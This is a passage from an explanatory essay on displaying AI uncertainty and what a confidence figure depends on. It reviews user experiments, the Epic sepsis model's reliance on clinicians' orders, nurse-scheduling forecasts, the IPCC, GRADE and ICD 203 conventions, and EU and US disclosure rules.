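The certainty figure may have confused people too. The instructions described it as confidence that the verdict was correct, but the researchers based their measure of uncertainty on entropy. A figure of 31% cannot be the probability of the model's preferred verdict, because the model assigned probabilities to three options (true, false and not enough information), and the largest of three must be at least 33%. Someone who took 31% literally would have concluded that the verdict was probably wrong, even if it was the model's best guess by a wide margin.

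Some participants complained that the uncertainty explanations were "very contradictory and confused". An accurate account of conflicting evidence can sound like this because it has to mention passages on both sides. Readers may then blame the system for a contradiction in the documents. A display could reduce this by stating the conflict directly, for example "one trial found fewer infections and another found no difference", instead of listing each passage and its effect on certainty.

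### Showing uncertainty for words, steps or whole answers

A language model may be sure of some claims in an answer and unsure of others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether people benefit from seeing which parts of an answer are uncertain. They randomly assigned 192 people to one of four displays and gave them eight difficult medical questions. The AI answered half of the questions incorrectly, and participants could follow links or search the web before answering.

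One group saw the answers with no uncertainty. Another saw a bar with one figure for the whole answer. The remaining two displays were more detailed:

- **Reasoning steps.** A diagram showed the main claim connected to the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure for each.
- **Words.** Each word had a red background that was darker when the word was more uncertain. A slider let people hide the colour on words below a chosen level.

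The diagram comes closest to a display of dependencies, since it connects the doubt about a conclusion with doubts about particular reasons.

| Display | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answers | Web searches and link checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | No increase | Lower | No reduction reported |
| Reasoning steps | No increase | Lower | Fewer |
| Words | Higher | No reduction reported | No reduction reported |

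These comparisons are with the group that saw no uncertainty. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and Villavicencio and colleagues think this may be because the questions were difficult.

The results cast doubt on the claim that detail makes people more careful. People who saw uncertainty for reasoning steps felt less sure of their answers but did less to verify them. They seem to have treated the figures in the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence, even though those figures came from the same language model as the answer. If the model was wrong about a disease, its confidence estimate could easily be wrong too, and people could only discover that by checking an outside source.

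The way the researchers calculated the word colours may explain why agreement rose with them. A word's uncertainty was one minus the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.74 and the uncertainty is 26%. The probability of producing all three tokens is only 0.41, so averaging makes long words look more certain. Token probabilities also reflect the choice of wording. A model that is equally likely to begin a sentence with "patients" or "people" gives each a probability of 0.5, although no medical fact is in doubt. An answer in which a few unimportant words are red and the rest are pale could therefore look more reliable than an answer without colours. The experiment did not test this explanation.

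The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. Each level of detail required its own method of calculation. Villavicencio and colleagues kept the text of the answers the same and checked for obvious conflicts between the figures, but they didn't select answers for which the uncertainty was accurate. As with the fact-checking experiment, people might respond differently to displays that correctly showed where the model was wrong.

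None of these experiments displayed whether uncertainty was epistemic or aleatoric, so they cannot show whether knowing the type would help a doctor choose between consulting a colleague and ordering a different test. A display that shows the wrong type could lead the doctor to make the wrong choice.

### Sources and inconsistencies

A display can also name the source behind an answer and let people judge the source's quality. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues in which people answered questions with a language model's help. When the model's answers listed sources, people relied less on wrong answers and were more confident in their own answers, but they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

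People clicked so rarely that the contents of the sources can explain only part of the benefit. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to the credibility of the sources listed. Credibility was a reliable cue in this experiment because the researchers had chosen links to accurate, high-quality information. But a language model can cite a respected source for a claim the source doesn't support, which would mislead people who judge by the name alone. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that listing sources helps when nobody has vetted them.

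Warren and colleagues instead removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants complained that this made the documents hard to trust, and some looked for other signs of quality. One wrote that they would usually side with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing identified any source as respectable. This participant seems to have relied on numbers as a sign of quality in place of the missing names.

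On the ward, the confidence figure depends on where a note came from as well as what it says. A note that says "suspected infection" deserves more weight if a specialist wrote it after an examination than if a clerk copied it from an earlier form. An experiment that hides who wrote each note can't show whether doctors would use that information well.

The placement of evidence also affects how often people read it. Warren and colleagues found that about 64% of their 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In the earlier experiments they cite, 10% to 28% of people checked external links. Opening a box beside the claim takes less effort than visiting another website, but the tasks and participants also differed. A display that lists the transfer note as something a figure depends on should probably show the note, or at least let people open it with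 one click.

Inconsistencies may help people for a different reason. A person who notices that an explanation contradicts the verdict, or that a document doesn't support the explanation, has a reason for doubt even without knowing the answer. One of Warren and colleagues' participants wrote that the explanations let them "spot errors in the AI's logic". Warren and colleagues also cite Si and colleagues, who found that language models' explanations can increase overreliance, but that contrasting information can help people reason more critically about the predictions.

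This advantage depends on readers noticing flaws in the explanation, which they may not be able to do when a wrong answer is explained fluently and consistently. As models improve, their explanations of wrong answers may contain fewer contradictions, so a benefit measured with the flawed explanations of a 14-billion-parameter model may not last. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* raises a similar concern, that more powerful models could write more persuasive misleading explanations.

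### Fewer checks or better ones

Some explanations reduced checking in both the experiments by Warren and colleagues and those by Villavicencio and colleagues. This doesn't necessarily undermine the main argument for displaying dependencies, which is that people will check the right thing. They could catch more errors with fewer checks if they chose those checks better.

A hypothetical example shows how accurate the explanations would have to be. Suppose each of 100 patients has a confidence figure that depends on one faulty input out of four, and a doctor has time to check one input per patient. Without an explanation, the doctor checks a random input for 83 patients. With an explanation, the doctor checks an input for only 55 patients, but always the one the display names. These rates come from the fact-checking experiment, where they are the shares of people who opened all the documents.

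| | Checks made | Checks that find the fault | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 83 | 25% | 21 |
| Explanation that is right 80% of the time | 55 | 80% | 44 |
| Explanation that is right 38% of the time | 55 | 38% | 21 |
| Explanation that is right 10% of the time | 55 | 10% | 6 |

The explanation helps here if it names the faulty input more than 38% of the time. Below that, the doctor would find more faults by ignoring it. This threshold assumes the doctor would otherwise choose at random, which real doctors don't do. An experienced doctor who would find the fault half the time unaided would need an explanation that is right at least 75% of the time. Following a poor explanation would therefore reduce accuracy most for the doctors with the most expertise.

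Warren and colleagues counted the documents people opened, but the count does not show whether these included the one responsible for the uncertainty, so fewer checks could mean either complacency or efficiency. Overreliance was similar in all three groups, which gives some support to efficiency, since a large drop in useful checking should have led people to rely on wrong verdicts more often. The similarity is also consistent with many checks having been useless to begin with.

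There is less evidence on mental load. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which people saw each step of a language model's plan. Seeing the steps made people more critical, but it also overloaded them and did not improve their performance with the AI. The complaints about confusing uncertainty explanations and the misread numbers in Le and colleagues' experiments also suggest that some displays are hard to use. A list of one or two dependencies might avoid these problems, but it would leave out combinations that matter.

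### An experiment that would decide between the two views

To separate the value of knowing a true cause from the effect of reading any explanation, researchers need to compare true explanations with false ones. A suitable experiment would give the same advice about the same patients to four groups of doctors, chosen at random:

1. **No confidence.** The display shows only the advice.
2. **Confidence alone.** It adds a calibrated percentage.
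3. **True dependencies.** It adds the percentage and the input, source or assumption that moves it most.
4. **False dependencies.** It adds the percentage and something that hardly moves it.

The researchers could use a simple model whose structure they know, and confirm that the confidence figure depends on a factor by changing that factor and recomputing the figure. The true and false explanations would need to match in length, format and tone. Other doctors should first check that they are equally plausible, because participants might otherwise reject the false ones on sight.

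The doctors would record their own opinion before seeing the advice. They could then make one check per patient, such as repeating a blood test or calling the other hospital, and the check would reveal the correct information. The experiment needs this check to test the main argument fairly, because knowing what to check only helps someone who can check it. The records should come from past patients with known diagnoses, so that nobody is treated on the basis of a false explanation.

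Each doctor might see 40 pieces of advice, 20 with a confidence of 90% and 20 with a confidence of 60%. If 18 of the first group and 12 of the second are right, the figures are perfectly calibrated, but ten pieces of advice are still wrong, including two given with 90% confidence. The two views lead to different predictions about how often doctors will adopt the wrong advice.

| Comparison | If knowing the cause helps | If explanations mainly persuade |
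|---|---|---|
| True dependencies and confidence alone | Less overreliance with true dependencies | More overreliance with true dependencies |
| True and false dependencies | Less overreliance with true dependencies | No difference |
| False dependencies and confidence alone | No benefit from false dependencies | More overreliance with false dependencies |

Comparing the first two groups would also provide the missing evidence on whether a numeric confidence figure causes overreliance by itself. Recording which input each doctor checks would show whether displaying true dependencies works by directing attention, as claimed in the main argument. If mental load is the problem, doctors in both explanation groups should take longer and make more mistakes of every kind, including rejecting correct advice.

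Overreliance cannot be the only outcome measured, because a display that made doctors reject all of the model's advice would eliminate it. The main score should cover all final decisions and weight them by harm, with a missed case of sepsis again counting four times as much as an unnecessary treatment. Trust and satisfaction are worth recording, but a display that doctors like should not be rated above one that leads to less harm.

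Such an experiment needs far more than five people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%, it would need about 350 independent decisions on wrong advice in each of the two groups being compared. Because decisions by the same doctor resemble each other, each doctor's ten decisions on wrong advice count as only about five independent decisions if the correlation between them is 0.1. Each group would then need about 68 doctors, and the whole experiment about 270. Detecting smaller effects, or effects on the confident errors alone, would take many more doctors.

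None of the experiments described here made this comparison. Villavicencio and colleagues came closest, with groups that saw no uncertainty, a single figure or more detailed displays, but they did not compare true explanations with false ones. Doing so would also help developers who already think explanations are useful, because it would show how often explanations must be true for the display to do more good than harm. If true explanations prevented 10 errors per 100 patients and false ones caused 15, more than 60% would have to be true.

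## Professional users, deployed systems and rules for stating assumptions

Most experiments so far have tested members of the public. Unlike these participants, professionals have information about a case that the model lacks, are short of time, and are accountable for the result. Studies of professionals in their own field can show whether a display suits their work, but most of these studies are small and many have no comparison group.

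### SepsisLab and the missing laboratory results

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis model at work. All six ignored its score. They said alerts often arrived hours after they had begun treatment, but hospital policy still required staff to respond to each one. Epic's interface listed how much each factor contributed to the score, but only one of the six knew this, because the list was hard to find. An experiment that shows every participant such a list would miss this problem.

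Zhang and colleagues then built SepsisLab, a prototype that predicts the risk of sepsis over the next four hours and shows how missing laboratory results affect the prediction. It chooses which tests to suggest in four steps:

1. It fills in the missing results many times with random values from a bell curve and makes a prediction each time.
2. It takes the standard deviation of these predictions as the uncertainty, U.
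3. For each missing test i, it draws 500 possible results. It recalculates the uncertainty for each result, with the other tests still missing, and takes the average, Uᵢ.
4. It ranks the tests by U − Uᵢ, the expected drop in uncertainty, and suggests the top five.

Suppose a patient's lactate and white cell count are both missing, each is equally likely to be normal or high, and the two are independent.

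| | Normal white cell count | High white cell count |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 10% risk | 30% risk |
| High lactate | 70% risk | 90% risk |

The four predictions have a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Knowing the lactate would leave two predictions 20 points apart, with a standard deviation of 10, while knowing the white cell count instead would leave two that are 60 points apart, with a standard deviation of 30. SepsisLab would therefore rank lactate first. A doctor can select a test on the screen and see how much the range around the prediction should narrow.

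The range covers only the uncertainty from missing results. Once both results are in, it shrinks to a single value, even if that value is a 30% risk, which leaves open whether the patient will develop sepsis. The ranking also doesn't account for whether a result could change the treatment. *DECIDE-Lab* uses value of information to choose tests and includes a sepsis example, but presents the example as a demonstration, not a clinical protocol.

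Zhang and colleagues tested the suggestions on past patients' records. The model's AUROC was 0.79 with no laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that the algorithm selected, and 0.90 with all of them. The comparison does not include a random 9.6% or the tests a doctor would have ordered first, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the algorithm's selection. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a follow-up in which adding 8% of the new data cut the model's uncertainty by 70%. Neither result shows whether doctors who use the model recognise sepsis sooner.

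In the 2023 evaluation, only the same six clinicians used the prototype, trying it on ten past patients for about half an hour. All six liked the test suggestions, although one warned about too much information at once. The researchers recruited the six through colleagues and acquaintances, so they were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, six favourable opinions out of six would be compatible with as few as 54% of clinicians liking the suggestions. The evaluation had no group that worked without SepsisLab, and it did not measure diagnoses.

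### Physicians who improved on poor advice

Larger studies with professionals are possible. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each and asked them to choose fluids and drugs for blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format of AI advice and gave them no advice on one case.

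| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats differed significantly from no advice, but a single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options to avoid. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a better treatment close to it. A study that records only whether people adopt advice would count these choices as rejections and miss the advice's influence. The experiment varied how prescriptive the AI's advice was, but did not test whether physicians benefit from seeing what a recommendation depends on. It suggests that extra information can hinder them. One physician who saw several options found it frustrating "to get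 opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

### Uncertainty in nurse scheduling

Ward managers plan shifts weeks ahead, without knowing how many patients will need care or how many nurses will be ill. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a system that forecasts both. The 16 participants (12 ward managers or assistant managers and four registered nurses) each used three versions of the forecast.

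| Version | Average confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Forecast line only | 5.00 |
| Line with a shaded range of possible values | 3.94 |
| Line, range and last month's forecasts beside the actual values | 4.44 |

Only the difference between the first two versions was statistically significant. A fall in confidence could be a good result, since managers should be less sure of a plan when they see that its forecast is uncertain. But most participants misread the range. A wider range meant a more uncertain forecast, but people often judged uncertainty by the range's highest point. If the forecast is 12 nurses with a range of 11 to 13 on Monday, and 8 with a range of 4 to 12 on Tuesday, they would call Monday the more uncertain day.

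Rollwagen and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when someone names exactly the right days and 0 when every day named is wrong. With the shaded range, participants averaged 0.94 for finding days that needed a change of plan, but only 0.38 for finding the days when demand was least uncertain and 0.31 for the days when absences were most uncertain. They made these errors even though a note on the screen explained how to read the range. The lower confidence may therefore reflect confusion about the chart more than doubts about the forecast.

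Confidence also had no statistically significant relationship with how well people answered the questions (p = 0.232), but this is a weak result because so few people took part. The estimate is compatible with confidence being almost four points lower for a perfect score than for a score of zero, or about one point higher. The questions tested whether people read the forecast correctly, and the researchers did not check whether the resulting shift plans had enough nurses. They also drew the ranges by hand to suit the tasks, so the study shows how people read a range but not whether a range from a real model would help them.

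Participants who understood the display still had to decide what to do about it. One asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Several wanted to know why the forecast was more certain on some days than on others, that is, what its confidence depended on.

In another part of the study, the system suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". People accepted an average of 4.50 changes with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly differed. Eye tracking showed that the share of viewing time spent on the plan fell from 73% to 65% when reasons were present. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people relied on the reasons instead of checking the plan, much as fact-checkers opened fewer documents when they were given explanations.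 But the total time people spent looking at the plan did not reliably change, so they may have read the reasons and still checked the plan.

### What students and clinicians say they want

*The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students’ Perspectives* (Toh, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 131 medical students in Singapore and China on AI for cancer screening. Explanations and uncertainty estimates made the AI more usable, but the researchers concluded that explanations need to be clinically relevant and uncertainty needs context. For instance, a student who sees that "smoker" contributes most to the uncertainty might still not know what to ask the patient.

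Practising clinicians seem to have similar wishes. *Primary care provider preferences regarding artificial intelligence in point-of-care cancer screening* (2025) analysed 99 responses from 733 potential respondents in the United States. Asked what explanation they wanted from a breast cancer model, 33% chose a percentage risk with the main risk factors behind it. This was the most popular answer, but 23% had no preference and 17% did not answer. People who care about AI may also have been more likely to return the survey. These preferences can help developers choose what to test, but the experiments with fact-checkers found that people can rate an explanation as helpful without making better choices.

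### A sepsis score that may have followed the staff

The Epic sepsis model shows how a hidden dependency can matter in a deployed system. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of US hospitals use the tool. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an evaluation of it at their own hospital. The journalist Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms. Epic objected that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. That doesn't explain the missed cases, because a lower threshold catches more patients.

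Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, criticised Epic's definition of sepsis in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. He said the company identified cases from billing records, although hospitals and departments bill differently, and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened. A doctor who sees only the score cannot know that a model trained on this definition learns to predict when staff will act, which may be later than when the patient becomes ill.

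A 2024 evaluation by Kamran and colleagues tested how the model performs when it must predict before staff act. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* reports that the study covered 77,582 patients, that the model updated each patient's score every 20 minutes, and that the researchers excluded scores from after a given point in the stay.

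| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All stages of the stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before staff ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

An AUROC of 0.53 means that the model ranked patients hardly better than chance. HealthITAnalytics reported these AUROC figures as the percentage of cases the model got right, which makes it sound as if a model scoring 0.53 catches half of all sepsis cases.

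Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she and her colleagues suspected some of the model's data reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Blood cultures and antibiotics appear in the record because a clinician was already worried. If the score then rises, a doctor may take it as confirmation, although it partly reflects that earlier worry. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis and orders a culture, and the order alone raises the score. If the doctor treats the higher score as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by four, the estimate rises to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

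The drop from 0.87 to 0.53 does not prove that the model uses the orders in this way. Patients also get sicker over time, so later readings are more informative even without any orders. A sensitivity test would be more direct. The developers could delete the order from the record, leave the patient's readings unchanged, and see whether the score falls.

Epic replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published findings of positive effects on patients. Both claims could be true, because a late alert may still help if it reminds busy staff to finish treatment they have started.

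The evidence on the newer version is better, though mixed. Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 encounters and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, but the model raised many alerts and only a small share were correct. They advise each hospital to validate the model locally and to silence some alerts. When Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores from before staff ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC fell slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under the other two. The large fall to 0.75 described earlier occurred only when they counted scores from before the first lactate order, a result they report for one definition. The model therefore appears to depend much less on what staff have already done than it did in 2024, but a hospital cannot assume that this dependence has gone.

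Evaluations of a model can also depend on what clinical staff suspected. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the older version in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a blood culture and an antibiotic. A patient whose infection nobody suspected would not count as a case, so the evaluation could not credit the model for detecting it.

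### How three professions state what a judgement rests on

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical guideline writers had to explain uncertain judgements long before AI systems did, and each group has written rules for doing so.

**Intelligence analysis.** Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the US Director of National Intelligence issued in its current form in 2015, sets standards for analysts' reports. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and distinguish information from assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They use fixed terms for the likelihood of an event, such as "likely" for 55–80%. Their confidence in a judgement is separate from that likelihood and depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level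 and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

In January 2025, for example, the CIA said with low confidence that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. "More likely" compares the two origins, and "low confidence" describes the evidence for that comparison. The statement, which was a public one and not an analyst's report, put both ideas in one sentence, and a reader could easily misread it as saying that a research-related origin was improbable.

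On the ward, a statement that follows the directive's rules might read: "There is a roughly even chance that this patient has sepsis. Our confidence is low because the estimate relies on an unconfirmed note from another hospital. The estimate also assumes that 10% of patients on this ward have sepsis. If only 2% do, the chance that this patient has it falls to 16%."

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time without a guide to the numbers, and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets after each term. A table that people could open with a click did not help much, which fits the finding that clinicians overlooked the explanations that were hard to find in Epic's interface.

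**Climate science.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. The authors use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can also estimate a probability, they add a likelihood term, such as "very likely" for at least 90%.

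For example, the panel's 2021 report estimates how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It gives a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. Rating the limits separately shows readers that the lower one has better support, which a single rating for the whole range would hide.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found that people in 24 countries took the likelihood terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range improved their interpretations. The study covered only the likelihood terms, so it doesn't show whether readers understand the grades for evidence and agreement.

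**Medical guidelines.** The GRADE system rates how certain the evidence is for each effect of a treatment, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that differ between studies
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in question
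- too few patients for a precise estimate
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

Raters can also raise the rating, for example when an effect is very large. If trials had serious problems of two kinds, raters would usually lower the rating from high to low and list both in a footnote.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines suggest giving patients with dangerously poor circulation at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours. The panel rated the quality of the evidence as low because no trial had compared different starting volumes. A doctor with a frail patient who might not tolerate that much fluid therefore knows that the number comes from observational studies.

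Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010), in *Summary-of-findings tables in Cochrane reviews*, tested the tables that reviewers use to present these ratings. In one of two small randomised trials, 93% of readers with a table answered a question about the results correctly, compared with 44% of readers without one. This shows that the tables help readers find results, but not that readers use the reasons for a lower rating when making a decision.

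| | Grades | Reasons the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Likelihood and confidence, separately | Sources, key assumptions and what follows if they are wrong |
| IPCC | Confidence, and likelihood where possible | Strength of evidence and degree of agreement |
| GRADE | Certainty of evidence | Any of five named problems with the studies |

The directive's rule on assumptions is the most useful one for an AI display to follow, because it requires writers to state what a judgement depends on and how that affects the judgement. GRADE's short list of reasons would be easier to automate and to compare between cases. In all three systems, however, the reasons are written by people who know the evidence. A language model could imitate any of these formats while giving reasons that had no effect on its confidence, so developers would still need to run a sensitivity test on each stated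 dependency.

### What the law makes suppliers disclose

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many medical products. Article 13 requires suppliers to provide instructions that let the buyer interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the supplier measured it, and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe the input data the system needs or the data used to train and test it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

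These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Under the Act as first passed, medical software that needs certification by an outside body belongs to the later group.

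In the United States, a 2024 federal rule called HTI-1 covers prediction tools that makers of certified health-record software supply with their products, which would include Epic's sepsis model. From January 2025, hospitals had to be able to see 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These include the tool's intended use, the criteria for including patients in the training data, how relevant those data are to the places that will use the tool, and the results of any outside validation. The makers must also say whether the tool uses certain personal characteristics as inputs, such as race or date of birth, but they don't have to list all the inputs.

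In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider reduction in regulation. The proposal does not change suppliers' duties until a final rule adopts it, so hospitals should check the current rule before they count on receiving the information. They can also ask for the same information in their contracts, in case the federal requirement ends.

Both laws apply to the system as a whole rather than to each figure it displays. A supplier could comply by stating in a manual that accuracy falls where sepsis is rare, but a doctor who sees "sepsis, 50%" would still not learn that the figure assumes a sepsis rate of 10%. Neither law clearly requires a supplier to disclose that its training data recorded sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. A hospital that wants to know should ask how the supplier defined the outcome, which inputs record staff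 actions, and how much the score changes without those inputs.
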